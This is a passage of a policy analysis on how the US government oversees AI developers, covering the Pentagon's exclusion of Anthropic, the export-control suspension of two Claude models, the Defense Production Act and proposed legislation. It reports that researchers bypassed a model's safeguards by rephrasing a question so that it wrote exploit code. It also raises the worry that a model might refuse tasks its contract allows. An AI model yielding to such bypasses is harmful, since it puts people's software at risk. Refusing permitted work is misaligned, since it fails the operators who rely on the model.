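The rulings are compatible on the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, whose definition is narrower. The rulings are harder to reconcile on why the Pentagon acted. A punitive motive was easier to see in Lin's case, which involved a ban across the whole government and an order to contractors to end unrelated business, than in the D.C. Circuit's, which involved only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. But Michael's memorandum was central to the government's case in both courts, and the judges drew opposite conclusions about the role Anthropic's public statements had played.

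On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, preferably with all the court's active judges. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat. The petition was still pending in mid-November. On November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because the full court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

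The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, an agency can use section 4713 against a supplier that openly restricts its product, but it should not base a long-term policy on a two-to-one decision that the full court may overturn.

### The Pentagon's case for a clean break

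Commanders need to know before an operation starts what their software will do. An unexpected refusal from a model that would be a nuisance in an office could get people killed in combat. Even a limit that the Pentagon and Anthropic both understand in general can be unclear in a particular case. For example, a drone might have a human operator at launch but choose its own target after losing radio contact, and the two could disagree about whether that was autonomous warfare.

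Michael told the California court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had proposed handling exceptions by requiring the Pentagon to call the company for permission in real time. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions, and the company may have seen the proposal as a concession. But a military that had to call a supplier during an operation would have a real reason to look for a different supplier.

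The Pentagon also cannot inspect a model the way it inspects an aircraft part. A language model's behaviour comes from its training, and testers find only the failures they think to look for. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. Anthropic trains Claude to follow broad principles, and a new version could apply one of them in a situation neither side had foreseen and refuse something the contract allows.

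Cancelling Anthropic's own agreement would not have solved this problem, because contractors had built Claude into their products. Lin suggested that ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, but the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might well include the standard version of Claude. The Pentagon therefore plausibly needed a power that reached beyond its direct contracts.

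Anthropic answered that its two limits were no surprise, since the Pentagon had used Claude under them since 2024, and that it had offered an orderly departure. Claude's replacements were black boxes too, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other such model. A vendor that shared Anthropic's reservations but kept quiet about them would be more dangerous to rely on, because the Pentagon could not plan around limits it did not know about.

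The Pentagon's argument justifies removing Claude from systems that commanders depend on, but it doesn't justify stopping an aircraft maker from using Claude in its payroll office or a housing agency from using it at all.

### What the exclusion achieved

Anthropic never accepted the terms. A threat gives officials leverage while they can still choose not to carry it out, but the president acted before Hegseth's deadline had passed. Hegseth then called the decision "final", which gave Anthropic less reason to make concessions, though Michael kept exchanging drafts with the company until March 4. The government's lawyers later argued that a signed contract would not have removed the risk, so another vendor facing the same threat might reasonably wonder whether giving in would protect it.

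The government's continued interest in Anthropic's products also weakened the threat. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the company's Mythos model. Lin cited these talks as evidence that the government did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

The exclusion may have had more influence on other companies. OpenAI signed within hours, and by early May eight technology firms had agreements for classified networks. But Hegseth had told Anthropic on February 24 that other vendors did not share its objections, so some of them would probably have signed anyway. OpenAI also tightened its surveillance wording a few days after the exclusion, and it would hardly have asked for more restrictions if fear had been its only motive.

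Rivals could draw different lessons as the case went on. In February they saw that refusing a contract term could endanger a company's civilian business. Over the spring and summer they saw Anthropic's revenue grow and a court reject the broadest measures. The September ruling made refusal riskier again, because an openly stated restriction can now count as a supply chain risk. A developer's staff may still push it to refuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google, for example, filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

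Companies could also respond by avoiding defence work. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the D.C. Circuit's decision creates uncertainty for commercial firms that want to work with the national security agencies. Its members have an interest in saying so, but leading chipmakers have already shown that companies with large civilian markets can turn the Pentagon away. If more companies did so, the Pentagon would have fewer vendors to choose from in its next dispute.

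#### Risk oversight

Excluding Anthropic gave the Pentagon no oversight of AI risks. Officials gained no new test results, no access to the company's laboratories and no say over which models it released. The Pentagon had been seeking use rights and had not asked for oversight.

The exclusion may even have reduced what the government could learn. The Pentagon had tested each new Claude model before using it, and has no need to test a product it no longer buys. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders after the president's post. It is unclear whether the orders interrupted any research into what information AI models can give about such weapons.

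Developers also have less reason to be candid. Michael treated an Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation as evidence of risk, so a company that notices a possible problem with its model might now not ask about it. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse".

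An agency could use section 4713 to obtain oversight if it asked to inspect how a developer protects its models. The law covers the risk that anyone, including a foreign spy with access to the developer's systems, might tamper with a product or extract data from it. Even Henderson's reading would cover a spy's tampering, since it is hostile and deceptive. The agency could warn a developer with weak security that it will exclude the developer's models unless the developer allows the inspection. The developer could avoid exclusion by fixing the weakness, and contractors would know which products to remove and why. If the developer refused, it would lose that agency's business but could keep selling the same model to everyone else.

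## Giving orders without buying: export controls and the Defense Production Act

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to stop Anthropic from offering two Claude models. Export law applies to a company whether or not the government buys from it. The president can also use the Defense Production Act to order companies to serve the government first, and the Federal Trade Commission can demand their records. The government has these powers in full whether it is a company's only buyer or a minor customer.

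### Is-informed letters

US export controls cover goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department usually publishes what it controls, so a company can look up whether it needs a licence. The department can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for something the published rules allow without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular Chinese buyers. It does not publish the letters, but it often follows them with a public rule.

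US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A government letter restricting exports can therefore stop a company in California from sharing a product with some of its own engineers.

When a company needs an export licence, officials can refuse it, grant it only for some users, or attach conditions. The company cannot export the product until it has the licence, so it loses sales every day the negotiation lasts.

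### The order of June 12

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for testing the most capable models before release. He had refused to sign a draft on May 21, reportedly after David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) describes the signed order as a scaled-back version, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a leaked draft. The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the system.

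Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, while that work was still under way. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The company had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private specialists.

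The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm also warned businesses that they might be using the models unknowingly, through office software that passed requests to Claude automatically.

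On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Mythos was the less protected model, but it came back first because officials could choose who used it. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

The executive order barred only its section on model testing from authorising mandatory licensing, and another clause left each agency's existing legal powers intact. The letter was therefore consistent with the order's wording, even though it affected Anthropic much as a licensing system would have. When the controls ended, Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

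### How serious the flaw was

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers only had to rephrase a question, according to media reports cited in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). Anthropic says they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Other press accounts, summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), described a much more serious bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted ability to find and exploit unknown flaws.

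Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its older Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. In a letter organised by the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, dozens of security executives called the capability normal for any model built to write secure code.

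This is good evidence that the researchers' examples were harmless, but weaker evidence that the bypass itself was. A method that works on an easy task might also work on a hard one, and officials had reason to worry about the abilities that the safeguards restricted. InfoQ (2026) reported that Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities and that no tester had found a bypass that worked across many tasks. The government gave the company only verbal evidence at first, and outsiders had even less information.

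Amazon's role also drew suspicion because it sells rival models. Roytburg notes a more generous explanation, that Amazon's researchers were alarmed by what they saw. Some reports suggested that they told Anthropic before telling the White House.

### Whether the department had the power

The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

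The biggest doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The customer receives answers but never the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate such access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department cannot do so now. The department has a better argument for controlling the answers, since working attack code might be controlled technology even when the model that produced it is not.

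The letter's scope is also hard to defend. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter covered Canadians and Germans too. Even if the department argued that anyone online can hide their location, that would not explain why the letter included Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company already knew.

Companies have limited ways to challenge such a decision. The 2018 act exempts the department from the general statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger mostly has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on the ground that officials had exceeded their powers. The suit was still pending when the controls ended, and by then officials had obtained changes from Anthropic without any court deciding whether they could demand them.

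### What Anthropic gave, and what officials could inspect

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report. The company says it works in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with company engineers to help the testers
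- quick notice of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Some of what Anthropic offered continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of it resulted from the order.

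The letter gave officials no right to enter Anthropic's offices, question its engineers or run a test. Government researchers did test the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic cooperated because it needed permission to sell again and this was the quickest way to get it. The commitments also include little about how Anthropic protects its weights from theft, an issue unrelated to a bypass of Fable's safeguards.

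Officials never published how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model, and weeks of joint testing before the launch had not produced an agreed threshold. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw models over narrow bypasses, new releases would halt across the industry.

The closest thing to a standard is a scale that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting. It scores a bypass on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Going by Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on added ability and number of tasks. It would score high on ease of use if rephrasing a question was enough. Someone still has to decide which combination of scores justifies a recall, and the companies have a commercial interest in setting the threshold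 high. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish technical limits in a holding category of its control list, so that every developer would know what might trigger a licence requirement.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to help industry meet the needs of the Korean War. Under Title I, the president can make a company accept a government order and fill it before its other work. If an AI developer had too little computing capacity for all its customers, the Pentagon could use such an order to be served first. The act also protects the company from damages claims by customers it has to keep waiting.

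The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president may use this power when he deems it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He must also find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the government could not otherwise get it without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The statute requires those findings for controlling a material's general distribution in the marketplace, so an order aimed at one supplier may not need them.

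According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the Defense Production Act originally let the government requisition property and control prices and wages, but Congress allowed those powers to expire in 1953. A president therefore cannot use the Act to seize a model's weights. A company that wilfully disobeys a priority order faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is negligible for a large developer, but the people responsible can go to prison for up to a year.

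#### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap spending law, moved the date to December 11. President Trump signed the stopgap in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. He used the Act again in October, for oil, as Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026) reported. In early December 2026 the Act is still in force, but only for a few more days unless Congress extends it again.

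Congress has let the Defense Production Act lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably still place priority orders under contracts that already carry a rating.

In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That might not restrain a president much, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have already turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention.

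#### The threat to Anthropic

When Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February to use the Act, he did not specify what he would order. The easiest order to defend would have been one requiring Anthropic to keep supplying Claude on the existing terms. The Pentagon might have needed such an order if Anthropic had cut it off before a replacement was ready. But Anthropic was offering an orderly handover, and the dispute was about its two limits on the use of Claude.

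An order to supply Claude without those limits would have been harder to defend. The Pentagon could argue that the power to make a company perform a contract is of little use if the company can dictate the terms. Anthropic could cite Commerce Department regulations, which let a supplier reject a priority order when the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic had kept both limits for two years, which suggests they were regularly established. But it had relaxed other parts of its usage policy for the Pentagon's partners, so the government could argue that Anthropic's terms for military customers were negotiable.

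The Act is an even weaker basis for making Anthropic retrain a model that refuses certain tasks. The same regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a Claude without those refusals is arguably a different product. The government could cite March 2020, when Trump used the Act to make General Motors build ventilators, which it did not normally make. But General Motors was already preparing to produce them with a specialist manufacturer. Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment protects it from being forced to train a model to give answers the company objects to, though the courts have not settled that question.

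Forced retraining would also make little practical sense. The government later told a court that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models. If officials believed that, they should worry even more about a model that Anthropic had been forced to alter. The threat also implied that Claude was too important to lose, which conflicted with the supply chain designation's premise that it was too dangerous to use.

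### Demanding information

Section 705 of the Act is closer to risk oversight. Even if the government buys nothing from a company, the president can demand reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect the company's records and premises where this is needed to administer the Act. Administering the Act includes studying whether American industry can support national defence.

President Biden relied on this power in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which told the Commerce Department to make companies developing the most powerful models report their training plans, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report very large computing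 clusters, defined partly by a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that rate would reach the main threshold in about 12 days.

In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but did not finish it before Trump took office. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back, January 20, 2025. A second order that month, reproduced by Counsel Stack, described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation.

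Under the reporting duty, officials would have learned about security and test results from every large developer at once, which the 2026 contracts mostly did not provide for. Companies only had to report the tests they had chosen to run, though, and officials could not delay a release because of a bad result. Opponents could also argue that requiring regular reports on commercial products amounts to regulation, which Congress had not approved. But the armed forces now depend on these models, so how well companies secure them is a question about the defence industry. A future president could revive the duty, but only while the Act is in force, because the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* does not list the information power among the few provisions exempt from expiry.

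The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can also obtain documents by subpoena. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

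The commission can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertises strong safeguards while its own staff are recording failures, internal emails can reveal the discrepancy, which a test of the finished model might miss. But a subpoena is a poor way to learn about a new danger, because it mainly reaches records that already exist, and the commission has to ask a court to enforce it if the company refuses to comply. A subpoena also can't keep a product off the market.

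A settlement could last much longer than the investigation. The commission has often ended privacy and data security cases with 20-year orders that require regular outside assessments. Similar terms for an AI developer would give officials steadier information than Anthropic's voluntary commitments do, though only on matters related to the alleged violation. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

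### Choosing between the powers

| Power | Speed | Precision | Legal durability | Cost to the government's own aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Hours | Low, because it sorts users by nationality | Doubtful for online access to a model | High if it removes a tool that defenders use |
| Priority order | Days or weeks | High for deliveries, low for changes to a model | Strong for deliveries, weak for retraining | Companies may avoid defence work |
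| Information demand under the Defense Production Act | Weeks or months | High, because officials choose the questions | Fairly strong, but a new president can end it | Low, apart from the experts needed to read the answers |
| FTC subpoena | Months | Limited to possible consumer harm | Strong | Low |

The June letter was imprecise because nationality has little to do with the danger officials described. An American criminal could misuse the bypass as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept Fable running for Americans, and the letter would have done less to stop misuse. Developers now have a commercial reason to build nationality checks, so a second letter might not take a product offline for everyone.

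It also conflicted with the president's own cybersecurity policy. Under the June 2 order, officials were to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. The letter then took away two models that could find software flaws. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, pointed out that companies use the same models to fix their own code, so a shutdown hurts defenders as well as attackers.

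There is still a good case for a power this fast. A company may have released a dangerous model to hundreds of millions of people, and a contract, an information request or a new law would take too long. Publishing the reason immediately could also teach others how to get around the safeguards. Even Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

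The longer a shutdown will last, the more evidence officials should need to order it. Suppose a shutdown costs the company and its users $50 million a day and would prevent $5 billion of damage if the suspected flaw is real. An 18-day shutdown would cost $900 million, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 18 percent. If the shutdown lasted three days, it would cost $150 million and the threshold would fall to 3 percent. An emergency order based on thin evidence is therefore much easier to justify if officials have to review it within days.

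The argument against secret orders to individual firms is that nobody can tell whether officials treat companies alike. Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, but OpenAI is not known to have received a letter about it. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic three months before the June letter, and two days after the letter Hegseth posted that events were proving the Pentagon right. Just Security noted that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic, and argued that the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat and how to fix it.

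The public evidence suggests that the administration acted more out of alarm than revenge. Sacks wrote within days that it hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return as soon as possible, and the controls ended once Anthropic had fixed it. But an official who wanted to punish a company could have sent the same letter with as little explanation. Bove (2026) described the outcome as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

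Officials could make such a letter fairer without delaying it. They could tell the company in writing, confidentially if necessary, which behaviour worries them and which test would end the restriction. They could also set an expiry date, after which the department would have to justify a new order.

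## Requiring by statute what contracts once secured

The Commerce Department's June letter took two Anthropic models off the market but gave officials no right to inspect the company. A statute can grant the right to inspect every developer, including one that sells nothing to the government. The table compares the rights of a sole buyer during the Cold War with the nearest legal equivalents for AI firms.

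| What a sole buyer had | US proposals, none of them law | EU AI Act | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to records | Licensed private verifiers see unredacted records, and officials receive incident reports (FRONTIER) | The European Commission can demand documents and information | Regulators can make a firm explain its training data and algorithms |
| Resident inspectors | Government evaluators work inside the company (SAFE AI) | None, though the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model | Party branches in many firms, and state-appointed directors in a few |
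| Security vetting | An audited plan to protect model weights, and disclosure of owners (FRONTIER) | A duty to secure the model and the infrastructure it runs on | General cybersecurity and data laws |
| Testing before acceptance | Government tests before internal use or release (SAFE AI), or approval before release (MONITOR) | The developer tests, and the Commission can run its own evaluation | The firm tests its service and files the results before a public launch |
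| Power to stop work | Temporary emergency orders (FRONTIER), blocked releases and limits on the pace of development (SAFE AI) | Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market | Orders to correct or suspend a service |

An AI firm differs most from a weapons maker in testing. The Air Force could test a SAGE centre before relying on it. But an AI developer can use a new model in its own research long before releasing it, so a test just before release may come after the weights have leaked or the model has done damage in the laboratory. A law that covers internal use therefore gives officials much more leverage than one that covers only releases.

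Officials also need a legal order to stop an AI developer's work, because they can no longer stop it by ending their payments, the way the Air Force did with SAGE.

### Three proposals in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most capable models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

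**The FRONTIER Act.** Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version in the House in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that its duties grow with the developer's size:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks when deploying it, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
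- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion in such spending must hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, and let it see unredacted records at any time.

Developers would have to report an incident to officials within 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Most of the triggers, including the theft of model weights, require no actual harm. Few contracts oblige a developer to report such a theft. But a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing would fall below both revenue thresholds, however advanced its models were.

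The July bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and justify the order at a quick hearing if the developer demanded one. The June letter to Anthropic had none of these protections. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on such grounds, which would prevent a second letter of that kind.

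Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Other violations would cost up to $1 million a day. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May came to about $129 million a day, so the smaller maximum fine would be less than 1 percent of a day's revenue and the larger about 8 percent. The threat of prosecution would probably deter a developer of that size more than the fines would.

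The regulator would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, criticises the bill for saying so little about the office that would have to write them. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. It sets no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July text, would not override stronger state laws.

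Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require a licence for each advanced model before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which the Center for American Progress calls de facto licensing. In June, for example, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. Under a licensing law, developers would know in advance that they needed permission, and a court could examine the legal basis for a refusal. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on independent verification organisations for testing. The government would have to find or license enough of them before the system could work, whatever starting date Congress chose.

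The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to giving the government the powers of a sole buyer. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the developers used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed too dangerous. Developers would be liable for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions.

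The draft also lets CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development. Hashim and colleagues read this power, together with one to require human oversight, as enough to ban fully automated AI research. The Air Force could slow a project by delaying its next payment, but no American official can now slow the development of a commercial model without an emergency measure such as the June letter.

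Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, wrote the draft with a Republican, Celeste Maloy. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the draft as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon took about a year, from the first talks to the appeals court's ruling.

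An order to stop a model also works only if the developer can stop it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a separate bill in July that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Such a switch works for a model on the developer's own servers but cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

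Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one. Hashim and colleagues expect the Democrats to control the next Congress, but a bill would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Firms that negotiate hard over contracts also negotiate over laws. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws.

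The requirement to go to court would have helped Anthropic a great deal in June. The company could have kept selling until officials won a case, and its evidence about older models suggests that officials might well have lost. The draft would strengthen the firm's position if talks failed in any later dispute over a release.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. Hashim sees Anthropic's business interests prevailing over its stated concern for safety. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), other critics objected that the bill would let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts.

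That last objection also applies to the July FRONTIER Act, which also set a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries and reserved emergency orders for imminent catastrophes. The important difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary issue the order and defend it afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would keep the model on sale until a judge agreed. The government had blacklisted Anthropic and then shut it down within four months, so the company had an honest reason to want a judge involved, as well as a commercial one.

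The Next Web reported that, after the criticism, Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Critics could press for that change because they had the text, but they cannot do the same with the redacted parts of OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

### What the European Union and China obtain

The European Union buys little from the large AI developers, but it controls access to a market of about 450 million people. Its AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

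Under Articles 91 to 93 of the act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

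A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, three times the ceiling of OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, so companies have had little time to test them in court.

Unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, the Commission has a legal right to examine models, but mainly those on the European market. A developer that launched a model in America first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, might have few obligations in Europe until it started selling there. The act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. European officials get documents and a conditional right to test, but they have nobody stationed permanently in the laboratory.

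China's government acts earlier, before the public can use a service. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. A 2024 technical standard shows what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable. Under the standard, providers should also pay attention to biological weapons and to models that can copy themselves, but there is no pass mark for either.

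The Chinese state also has a presence inside some companies. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The US government got no board seat when it took nearly 10 percent of Intel. Chinese company law also requires firms to support Communist Party organisations, and the party's rules call for a branch wherever three or more members work.

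A director or a party branch can learn of a company's plans early and convey the state's wishes without a formal order, but may lack the skill to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The filing rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. The state therefore has strong control over what a chatbot may say, but its oversight of what a laboratory is building is much less certain. If the United States adopted this system, it would also have to accept that the state can influence a company without stating a legal reason.

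### Private inspectors inside the laboratories

Two American developers gave outsiders access before any law required it. On October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

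OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Even a short delay can matter, because a warning published after a model's release comes too late to inform the decision to release it.

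| | Government plant representative | Private evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | The government's contract | The company's agreement |
| Who receives the findings | Defence officials | The company, and the public after any redactions |
| What happens if the inspector objects | Officials can refuse the product or withhold payment | The company decides what to do |
| Main weakness | The customer may want the product to pass | The company may not renew the access |

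Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Both see daily work instead of a report prepared for them, and evaluators who understand the technology may notice more than a defence official would. METR also works at both companies, so it can notice when one takes a precaution that the other has skipped. But bank examiners have a legal right of entry, and their agencies can order a bank to change its conduct, though their findings are mostly confidential. METR can tell the public about a danger but cannot order anyone to deal with it.

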